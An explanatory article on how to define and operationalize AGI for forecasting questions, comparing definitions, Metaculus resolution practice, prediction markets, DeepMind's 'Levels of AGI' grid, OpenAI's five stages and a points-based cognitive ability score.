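# Defining AGI for forecasting questions and capability scales

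## What a question about AGI must settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person across most mental tasks. Several leading AI companies say it is their goal. Forecasters try to predict when it will arrive, survey researchers ask experts about it, and at least one large commercial contract has included terms that depend on it. Yet people mean different things by the term. A forecast of AGI therefore has to start with an operationalization, which replaces the vague idea with conditions that someone can observe and check.

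### Three definitions that conflict

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Mark Gubrud worried that arms factories and armies able to run without people could expand faster than diplomacy could respond. He defined advanced AGI as AI that at least equals the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations", such as running a mine or planning a battle. Under this definition, the system does not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

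Few people read the paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, arrived at the same phrase, "artificial general intelligence", independently in the early 2000s. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel wanted a name for systems that could handle a wide range of problems, and had considered "real AI" and "strong AI" before Legg suggested this one. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that AGI means a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and possibly more. Unlike the paper's definition, his doesn't mention factories or armies, or compare the machine's complexity with the brain's.

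The third definition is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard here is performance at economically valuable work, and matching humans is no longer enough.

A system might outperform human workers, with little supervision, in jobs that together earn 60 percent of all wages, including accounting, software development and truck driving. But it might be unable to learn a card game by watching friends play for an evening, or to remember a name until the next day. If "most" means more than half of the wage bill, this system is AGI under the charter. It is not AGI under Legg's definition, because nearly anyone can learn the card game. It probably fails Gubrud's definition too, because 40 percent of paid work is a large exception to "essentially any phase" of industry. A second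 system might have no trouble with memory or card games, but perform every task only as well as an ordinary adult with no special training. It would meet Legg's definition and fail the charter's, because an untrained adult does not outperform accountants at accounting.

Each definition also has its own gaps. In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) object that Gubrud's wording mixes what a machine can do with how its workings compare to a brain's. They note that Legg's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people it means. They fault the charter for leaving out abilities without a clear market value, such as emotional intelligence, and for implying that a system must be in use before it counts as AGI, when law or custom could keep a capable system out of use for years.

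Legg has since distinguished minimal AGI, which handles the mental tasks most people perform, from full AGI, which also covers exceptional feats such as devising a new scientific theory, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expected three to six years between the two, so by his estimate the choice of label alone moves the date by that much. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a stricter definition than Legg's minimal one. It requires the AI to automate "the vast majority" of non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months. Companies' emphasis on AGI can also change. OpenAI's newer statement of principles gives AGI less prominence than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). It is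 better for a question writer to quote a company's definition in full than to link to it, because the company may rewrite the page.

### The parts of a forecasting question

Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from volunteers and scores them once the outcome is known, includes a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to say definitely whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, because people with a perfect view of 2050 would still argue about what decline means. The guidelines suggest breaking such a theme into narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

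That narrower question has all the parts a forecast needs. The event is a fall in the rankings, the threshold is first place, the deadline is 2050 and the source of evidence is the Fund's own list. The judge is Metaculus, whose administrators alone can issue a resolution, the official ruling on a question. A rule also covers one unclear case, allowing Metaculus by default to use a functionally equivalent source if the list stops appearing. "When will AGI arrive?" has only an event, which is undefined. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to the failures of technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" as an example of a term with too many meanings.

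Metaculus compares the written conditions, or resolution criteria, to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also becomes less useful, because it averages answers to two different questions. Administrators therefore go by the text of the criteria wherever they can, and the background material above it does not normally count. Under its guidelines, Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. A serious claim to have built AGI would take much longer, although Metaculus makes exceptions for questions it considers important enough.

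Some questions still can't be resolved from their text. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear. One question depended on whether at least 100 Russian troops entered Kyiv before the end of 2022, and nobody could find clear evidence either way. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording is not. This happened to "When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?" because researchers use "ignition" in several senses and count the energy going in and coming out differently. Forecasters get no score in either case. A question about AGI could have the same problem, because "AGI" also sounds like a technical threshold but specialists use it in several senses.

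Failures of this kind are fairly common. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8 percent. It estimates a rate of about 4 percent for questions written by its own AI system, based on three annulments in a sample of 100 that a forecaster checked by hand. All three were annulled because data was missing, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the collection. Those questions only had to last about three months. A question about AGI may stay open for decades, and its sources, tests and the companies it mentions all have to last that long or have substitutes.

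Metaculus also annuls questions that have no workable route to one of their answers. Legg's proposed test shows how easily this can happen. Legg told Patel that a system should first pass a very broad suite of tests, and that people should then look for something that humans can typically do and the machine cannot. If they find one such thing, the answer is "not yet". A "yes" requires them to give up, but Legg set no limit in the interview on how long they must try. In the later version that The Decoder describes, teams have full access to the system's details and search for months. That version is nearly specific enough for a judge to use, but it still needs a set number of months and a list of who may take part.

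### How a forecast becomes a number

On Metaculus, each forecaster enters a probability or, for a question about a date, a curve that spreads probability over the years. The platform combines these into a community prediction based on the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. For dates, it shows the median and the lower and upper quartiles. In an invented example, a median of 2033 with quartiles at 2029 and 2045 means that the combined forecast puts a quarter of the probability before 2029, half before 2033 and a quarter after 2045. If the question's range has an open end, forecasters can also put probability beyond its last date, including for the possibility that AGI never arrives.

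Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists a question about the arrival of AGI among the platform's most cited, and reports that events Metaculus rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Because that record comes from questions that have already resolved, it is good evidence that the method works in general, but weaker evidence that it can predict a date decades away under criteria nobody has yet had to apply.

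On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts that typically pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents on a contract priced at 30 cents, and purchases like that push the price up. This is why people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30 percent. That reading is less reliable for distant events. At 5 percent interest, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, so even a trader who is certain of the outcome has no reason to pay more, unless the platform pays interest on the stake. Traders are also betting on how the judge will rule, so if they expect an odd reading of the criteria, the price will reflect that.

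Surveys are simpler. Researchers might ask each expert for the year by which AGI has an even chance of existing, then report the median. With answers of 2029, 2032, 2040, 2060 and "never", the median is 2040, and it would stay at 2040 if "never" became 2061. Respondents usually answer once and get no score later. Although the spread of survey answers looks like the Metaculus quartiles on a chart, it measures how much respondents disagree, while the quartiles describe the uncertainty in a single combined forecast. That forecast could be very uncertain even if every contributor had entered the same curve.

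### Easy to settle, or worth knowing

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about AGI, which Fridman defined unusually as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of a billion dollars. Huang answered that this had already been achieved, then pointed out that Fridman "didn't say forever". The threshold is attractive because a company's valuation is often public and a billion is a definite number. But as Kahn notes, few AI researchers accept the definition, since a successful business may need only a fraction of the abilities people associate with general intelligence. The definition also doesn't specify how long the company must keep its value, as Huang noticed.

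A writer can nearly always make a question easier to settle by choosing something narrower and more public to measure, but each step in that direction gives a system more ways to meet the criteria without having general ability. Morris and colleagues warn that measures that are easy to automate or quantify may miss the skills people would value in an AGI. Broad wording such as "most economically valuable work" stays close to what worries a government or a trade union, but it is harder to settle because someone would have to compare machines with people across thousands of occupations.

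In its checklist for moderators, Metaculus asks whether a question is really about a named source or about the "true answer" behind it. For the hottest year on record the two are close, because NASA publishes a temperature series, but AGI has no comparable source. Metaculus also discourages questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, because a speaker under pressure tends to choose vague ones. This suggests trouble for markets on whether a company will announce AGI. The checklist also calls for a headline that matches the criteria exactly. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* calls this really hard, and adds that Metaculus questions sometimes resolve on a technicality, against a fairly clear common-sense answer.

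Leaving the details for later can make a question hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear what counted as "regularly", or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to decide. *Systematizing epistemics*, another LessWrong discussion, describes a choice between specifying the details at the start and stating principles with a procedure for deciding the details when they matter. With detailed criteria, forecasters know more exactly what they are predicting. But a writer specifying the details for AGI has to anticipate machines that do not exist yet, which makes the second approach more tempting than it would be for GDP.

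### The decisions, in order

1. Which abilities count? A plumber's work belongs to the economy and largely drops out of a definition limited to mental tasks.
2. How good must the system be? Matching people is a lower standard than outperforming them, and a system that succeeds half the time is a different thing from one that almost never fails.
3. Compared with whom? The candidates run from a typical adult through a trained worker to the best specialist in each field.
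4. On what share of tasks? OpenAI's charter has "most" and METR "the vast majority", while Legg would allow no gap that people can find with some effort. For a system with an uneven profile, far above people at some things and below them at others, the last few percent could take years.
5. At what cost? None of the three founding definitions mentions price. A system that drafts a contract for ten times a lawyer's fee has the ability and would put no lawyer out of work.
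6. Shown by what evidence? Morris and colleagues would accept a demonstration. A criterion that waits for actual use will usually give a later date for the same machine.
7. Judged by whom? The charter names nobody. On Metaculus it is the staff, who must apply whatever the question's author wrote, possibly decades earlier.

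## Choosing a level: graded scales of AI capability

AI systems improve gradually, but a forecasting question needs a single point at which its answer becomes yes. A graded scale marks several such points, so forecasters can specify which one a date refers to. Morris and colleagues proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in 2023 and last revised it in September 2025. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, counts it among the most cited recent attempts to define AGI.

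### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine earlier formulations of AGI or something close to it, among them Gubrud's, Legg's and OpenAI's. From these they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. Go by what a system can do, and ignore how it does it. An AGI doesn't have to be conscious or think the way people do.
2. Count both generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance, how well it handles them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could attempt so many things. Morris and colleagues reply that breadth is not enough if the system can do mathematics but often gets it wrong.
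3. Require mental tasks and leave physical ones optional. An AGI need not be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen, which is one of the tests Gary Marcus proposed. It does need "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
4. Accept a demonstration, without waiting for anyone to put the system to use.
5. Test with tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than the usual benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
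6. Define stages on the way to AGI as well as the destination.

### The grid

The scale itself is a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top. Morris and colleagues filled it in with examples in 2023:

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
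| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
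| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

To earn a rating in the last column, a system must meet the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it may do much better on some. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso" and is now called "Exceptional", so older forecasts may use the old name for the same standard.

The percentiles from Level 2 upwards refer to adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. If 4 percent of adults can translate from Japanese, the median translator is at the 98th percentile of all adults, above the 96 percent who can't translate and half of those who can. The median adult can't translate from Japanese at all, so a machine could meet a standard of median adult ability without being able to translate a sentence.

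The condition that AI be compared with skilled adults is easy to overlook. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, although their rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, but describes that level as the median human standard on most cognitive tasks and omits the word "skilled". Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both that paper and the one by Morris and colleagues. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* keeps the condition because employers hire specialists rather than people at random. A question that refers only to "Competent AGI, as defined by Google DeepMind" therefore has at least two readings, and the standard that omits "skilled" would probably be met sooner.

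The scale does help in comparing older definitions. Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for many of them, including Legg's, and place the standard in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. The second placement is debatable because the charter requires only that systems "outperform humans" at most economically valuable work. A system somewhat better than the typical worker might do that without reaching the 99th percentile on any task.

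The top level of the scale is artificial superintelligence (ASI), a general system that outperforms every human. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, requiring ASI to beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They fix the technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and people allowed any tool could in theory build a superintelligence and have it do the task.

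The same difficulty affects the lower levels, in a milder form. An accountant with an AI model in 2026 can do things that the same accountant could not do in 2019, so the 50th percentile of accountants may rise with each new model. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people in the comparison may use tools, and suggest that the answer should depend on the task. For example, they might judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a person driving a car that has modern safety aids. A forecasting question that may stay open for decades should specify which tools the people in the comparison may use and which year's people they are.

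### Autonomy on a separate scale

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition and put it on a separate scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability that probably makes it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
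| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Both work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does parts of the task | Advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
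| 5. Agent | The AI works on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

A more capable system gives people more of these options, but they don't have to choose the highest one. For example, a school might keep AI out of an exam that the AI could pass.

The last column of this table now looks outdated. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has autonomously found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Few people would call that system an Exceptional AGI. The 2023 paper allows for such cases, since it predicts that systems with uneven abilities will be given more autonomy on the tasks they do well. It also assumes that an AI at the Agent level will act as people intend without constant supervision and consult them when needed, and working alone for a long time is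 not enough to show that a system does either.

### What share of which tasks?

Morris and colleagues do not supply a test, which they say is too complex to build, and needs too wide a range of views, for a single paper. They also do not say what share of the tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100, because individual people also have gaps and still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere in the paper, they refer to performance on "most" tasks and say that a system passing "the majority" of a future benchmark would be general enough for practical purposes.

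The definition of "most" can change a system's rating by two levels. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 99, 95, 95, 92, 90, 70, 55, 40 and 20. Six of the scores are 90 or higher, and eight are 50 or higher. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means at least 80 percent, the system is only Competent. If it means at least 90 percent, the system is only Emerging, because Competent would require nine scores of 50 or higher.

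The result also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester splits each of the two weakest tasks into two similar ones, the list grows to twelve. The six high scores are then exactly half of the list, so the system is no longer an Expert AGI even under the most generous rule, although its abilities are the same. A tester could also make some tasks compulsory. Morris and colleagues don't settle whether to do this, but they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. If the task on which the system scores at the 20th percentile is learning a new skill, and a Competent AGI must be competent at that task, then the system is only an Emerging AGI, whatever share of tasks the rule requires.

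"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general system might do. This makes sense for research, since developers can train a system to do well on a fixed list. In a forecasting question, however, the criteria may change after people have made their forecasts. A question writer could avoid this by naming one version of the benchmark, but that version may be out of date by the time the question is resolved.

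Aguilera Briones is also concerned about who writes a definition. A company that benefits from a particular verdict may still propose a sound criterion, but its interest makes the criterion less suitable as a public standard, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Google DeepMind develops the kind of system that its researchers' scale would rate. Renaming Level 4 did no harm, but the researchers could change a percentile in a later revision just as easily.

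### The models of late 2026

The grid's Level 1 rating for ChatGPT and other chatbots dates from September 2023. At that time, the best language models were rated Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, and Emerging at most others, including mathematics.

Mathematics is now one of AI's strongest subjects. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. OpenAI used AI to prove that the equations of fluid flow with an outside force can break down after a finite time. The company also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Another AI run produced a proposed computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' speed advantage.

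Very few professional mathematicians ever prove a result of this kind, so Exceptional is a safe rating for mathematical research, and Superhuman is plausible. A famous proof shows a system's best performance, but its percentile also depends on how often it succeeds. The exact rating hardly matters for the general column, though. In the ten-task example, if the system outperformed every human on the two tasks where it scored 99, its level would stay the same under all three rules. A system moves up by improving on the tasks where it is still below the next standard.

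Todd listed such tasks in early 2026. He thought AI was worse than almost all people at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. It was also worse at navigating by sight, dealing with people trying to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. He rated the systems of the time as Emerging.

His list predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and parts of the list need updating. He put AI behind human experts at original research, which no longer holds for mathematics. Astra is also good at working out unfamiliar situations. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to explore a new environment and discover the goal without instructions. With software that preserved its reasoning between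 steps, it scored 99.9 percent. This gap is another reason for a question to state whether the system is the model alone or the model with the software around it.

AI systems are still weak at ordinary work. The best result Anthropic reported in November 2026 on the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, was 41 percent. If those projects represented all mental tasks, the system would fall short of Competent even under the rule requiring more than half.

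The scale has no newer official ratings of individual models. Its 2025 revision still lists Competent AGI as "not yet achieved", but it also still dates its assessment to September 2023, so it is poor evidence about later systems. The closest thing to an update is Genewein and colleagues' remark that current models are superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough" to be AGI, by which they mean Competent AGI.

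Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* rates Astra as "competent AGI" on Forrester's own four-stage scale. The first stage of that scale describes a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. On Google DeepMind's grid, a system limited to one domain would be narrow. Because both scales use the term "competent AGI", a careless judge could settle a question about one scale with a headline about the other.

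The models of late 2026 are still Emerging if the required share of tasks is near the very high percentage that Morris and colleagues have in mind, but they might already be Competent if a simple majority is enough. Nobody can determine which level the models have reached without a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not write one.

### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI has had a scale of its own, which ranks systems by what people can use them for. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages from a company document that Bloomberg had obtained:

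1. Chatbots, which hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization.

According to Quartz, a Reasoner should solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and an Agent should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI's executives placed the company at the first stage in July 2024, and a spokesperson said it was close to the second.

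These stages are easier to picture than percentiles but harder to use as criteria. The scale measures something different at each stage. Reasoners have to match a certain kind of person, while Agents have to keep working for a certain time. Innovators only have to "aid" in invention, and a search engine that finds the right paper for an engineer arguably does that. The descriptions also don't include a required success rate or number of fields.

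The order of the stages is also doubtful. The mathematical results of 2026 make a strong case that AI has reached the fourth stage. Yet in early 2026 Todd still thought that AI was bad at managing tasks longer than a couple of days, which systems at the third stage, Agents, are supposed to do. A system can therefore contribute to new discoveries while it is still unreliable as an Agent.

It is also unclear which stage counts as AGI. OpenAI devised the scale to track its progress towards AGI, according to Fortune (2024), but the names of the five stages don't show where AGI begins. The last stage, AI that can do the work of a whole organization, may lie well beyond human-level AGI, because no one person can do all that work. It resembles the threshold that Genewein and colleagues set for superintelligence, although many organizations are small and not very good at what they do.

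According to the 311 Institute, OpenAI wrote on X on 23 July 2024 that it was developing levels to "categorize and track AI progress", and called them a work in progress. In September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there" about AGI, but he did not tie the statement to a level. AGI Society notes that he gave no definition, test or threshold. The company may still use the levels internally, but outsiders can't check his statement against them.

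### The comparison with self-driving cars

In an early abstract for *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues (2023) hoped their scale would be useful in the way the levels of autonomous driving are. The later abstract leaves out this comparison, but the body of the paper still makes it. The driving levels, which the engineering association SAE International publishes, run from no automation to a car that can drive itself anywhere. They gave companies and regulators a common vocabulary, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wanted the same for AI, with tests and known risks attached to each level.

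The driving levels and the AGI levels measure different things, however. The driving levels mostly describe how a car and its driver share the work, including whether the driver must be ready to take over, so they have more in common with the autonomy levels than with the percentiles. Driving is also a single activity, and engineers can agree on what it consists of. Morris and colleagues would still class a car at the highest driving level as a narrow system, at Level 4 or 5 on their AGI grid.

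AI also hasn't developed in the order a graded scale suggests, with systems becoming competent at everything before they become expert at anything. Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI's capabilities will probably stay extremely uneven. If so, a system may completely change some professions while still rated at a low level because of a few things it can't do.

Morris and colleagues expected some of this. Their levels set a minimum for most tasks and allow any amount of extra ability on the rest. They warned that the order in which a system gains skills could matter for safety, for example if it learned a great deal about chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) develop the reply in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, where they describe a level as a floor with spikes of greater ability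 above it.

Scores from two of Google's models illustrate this unevenness. On the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored in about the top 3 percent of expert test-takers. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored in about the bottom 16 percent of people. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the same method puts the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, at roughly the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 68th on the puzzles. Its mathematics percentile was barely higher, but its puzzle percentile rose from below the Competent standard to well above it. These tests also have a ceiling. A perfect AIME score of 15 would be at about the 99.4th percentile, so the competition can't distinguish a model that is very good at school mathematics from one that can prove new theorems.

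Defining levels as floors addresses the objection that they require smooth progress, but it makes the scale stricter. The 2026 paper describes AGI as a floor "across all skills", while the original paper required a given level of performance only on most tasks. If that is taken literally, the system in the ten-task example has a floor at the 20th percentile and is rated Emerging, however well it does on the other tasks.

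It also raises the question of whether the level measures what people want to know. Morris and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that a model with an Emerging floor is less likely to have large effects on society, even if it is very good at mathematics, because it may lack the memory or planning to use that ability. They also say that highly uneven systems could transform parts of society long before any system reaches AGI. The events of 2026 fit the second claim better. Either the floor has risen further than the published ratings suggest, or a system with a low floor can already produce important mathematics and find hundreds of security flaws.

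A forecast for Competent AGI is therefore mostly a forecast of when AI will catch up on its weaker tasks. It is useful for predicting when a machine could take over nearly any desk job, but much less useful to a mathematician or a security engineer, whose work may change years earlier. In 2023 Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish each model's mix of levels in its documentation, so that users and policymakers could see where it was strong and weak.

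## Scoring a profile of mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) supplies the list of tasks that the "Levels of AGI" scale lacks and gives each item points, for a total of 100. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims people make for them; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the score.

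The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is the range of mental tasks a system can do, and proficiency is how well it does them. The definition excludes physical skills. It also excludes how much money a system makes, because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. A system with a full score could not necessarily do every job, since specialists know many things that a well-educated adult does not.

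### From intelligence tests to points

The list follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Researchers developed it from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at repeating digits backwards are usually also good at reordering a list of words, both tests probably measure the same ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

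Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each one 10 points. They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Examples of what a tester checks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions about a manual, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
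| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding a hidden rule, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally, drawing a diagram | 0 | 4 |
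| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading fast, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The rules for earning points differ from item to item. Common sense, for example, is worth 2 points, with no partial credit. To earn them, a model must score above 85 percent on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80 percent on a set about ordinary moral judgements.

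Science is also worth 2 points, but a model can earn them one at a time. It gets a point for each subject (physics, chemistry or biology) in which it achieves the top grade in the Advanced Placement exam, which American students take at school for university credit. That grade often puts a student in the top fifth of those who sit the exam. Because the total is capped at 2 points, a model with top grades in physics and chemistry gets full marks even if it fails biology.

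A model can pass a set of questions without having the ability they test, because its developer may have trained it on the same questions or very similar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want testers to reword the questions or write new ones, and they usually treat a good result on a public dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Other items depend on a tester's judgement, such as whether an artificial voice sounds natural, so two testers could give the same model different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a tester's judgement was reasonable. That works for research, but anyone writing a forecasting question based on the score would have to name the tester.

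GPT-5 lost 43 points, including all 10 for long-term memory storage. This domain covers things people remember every day at work and at home, such as a grocery list, the ending of a novel a friend was drafting yesterday, or the format the office agreed on earlier in the week. GPT-5 also lost all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and 7 of the 10 for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

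As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model had an official score. The mathematical proofs of 2026 would not raise the total, because the mathematics domain stops at calculus and GPT-5 already had full marks there. A newer model could gain points only in areas such as memory, vision and speed, and its developer's announcements may contain little about these that a tester could use.

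### What the average hides

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so a system that scores 100 percent in nine domains and 0 in the tenth gets 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, with memory storage as the domain at 0, and say that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. One zero makes the product zero, so the same system scores 0. This is harsh, since a system with nine perfect scores gets the same result as one that can do nothing. The geometric mean is also unstable. If the score in the tenth domain rises from 0 to 1 percent, the geometric mean rises from 0 to 63 percent, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 90 to 90.1 percent.

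Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between the two by averaging over a whole family of means. Let s₁ to s₁₀ be the ten domain scores, as fractions between 0 and 1. For any number p except 0, the generalised mean is:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even further. The coherence-based score is the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

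Score = ½ × (the integral of M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1)

In percent, the results for the two models are:

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 has 58 percent in the first column because Fourati used the first version of the domain scores, where GPT-5's total was one point higher.

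GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. The p = 0 column shows 16 percent because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. He does this because the formula is undefined at zero when p is negative. Replacing zeros with 1 percent instead would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39 percent and a coherence-based score of about 36 percent. The domain scores are whole points out of 10, so the tests can't distinguish a memory score of one millionth from one of 1 percent.

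Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61 percent, while its coherence-based score would more than double, to about 55. By design, a measure like this rewards a developer for fixing the worst weakness. Forecasting the score would therefore mostly mean forecasting when one ability rises above zero.

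Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason for the share of puzzles a model solves to match the share of human abilities it has.

The choice of mean matters only if a question sets its threshold below 100 percent, because a gap in any domain keeps every kind of mean below 100. With a threshold of 95 percent, for example, a system could qualify under the arithmetic mean with full marks in nine domains and half marks in memory storage. A minimum score for each domain would prevent this and would be easier to explain than an integral.

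### Weights, tools and human minds

The total depends heavily on the choice to weight all domains equally. If the three memory domains counted double, GPT-5 would score 50 percent. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double instead, it would score 66 percent. Equal weighting also produces odd results for single items. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as judging which of two notes is higher. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other weightings could be reasonable.

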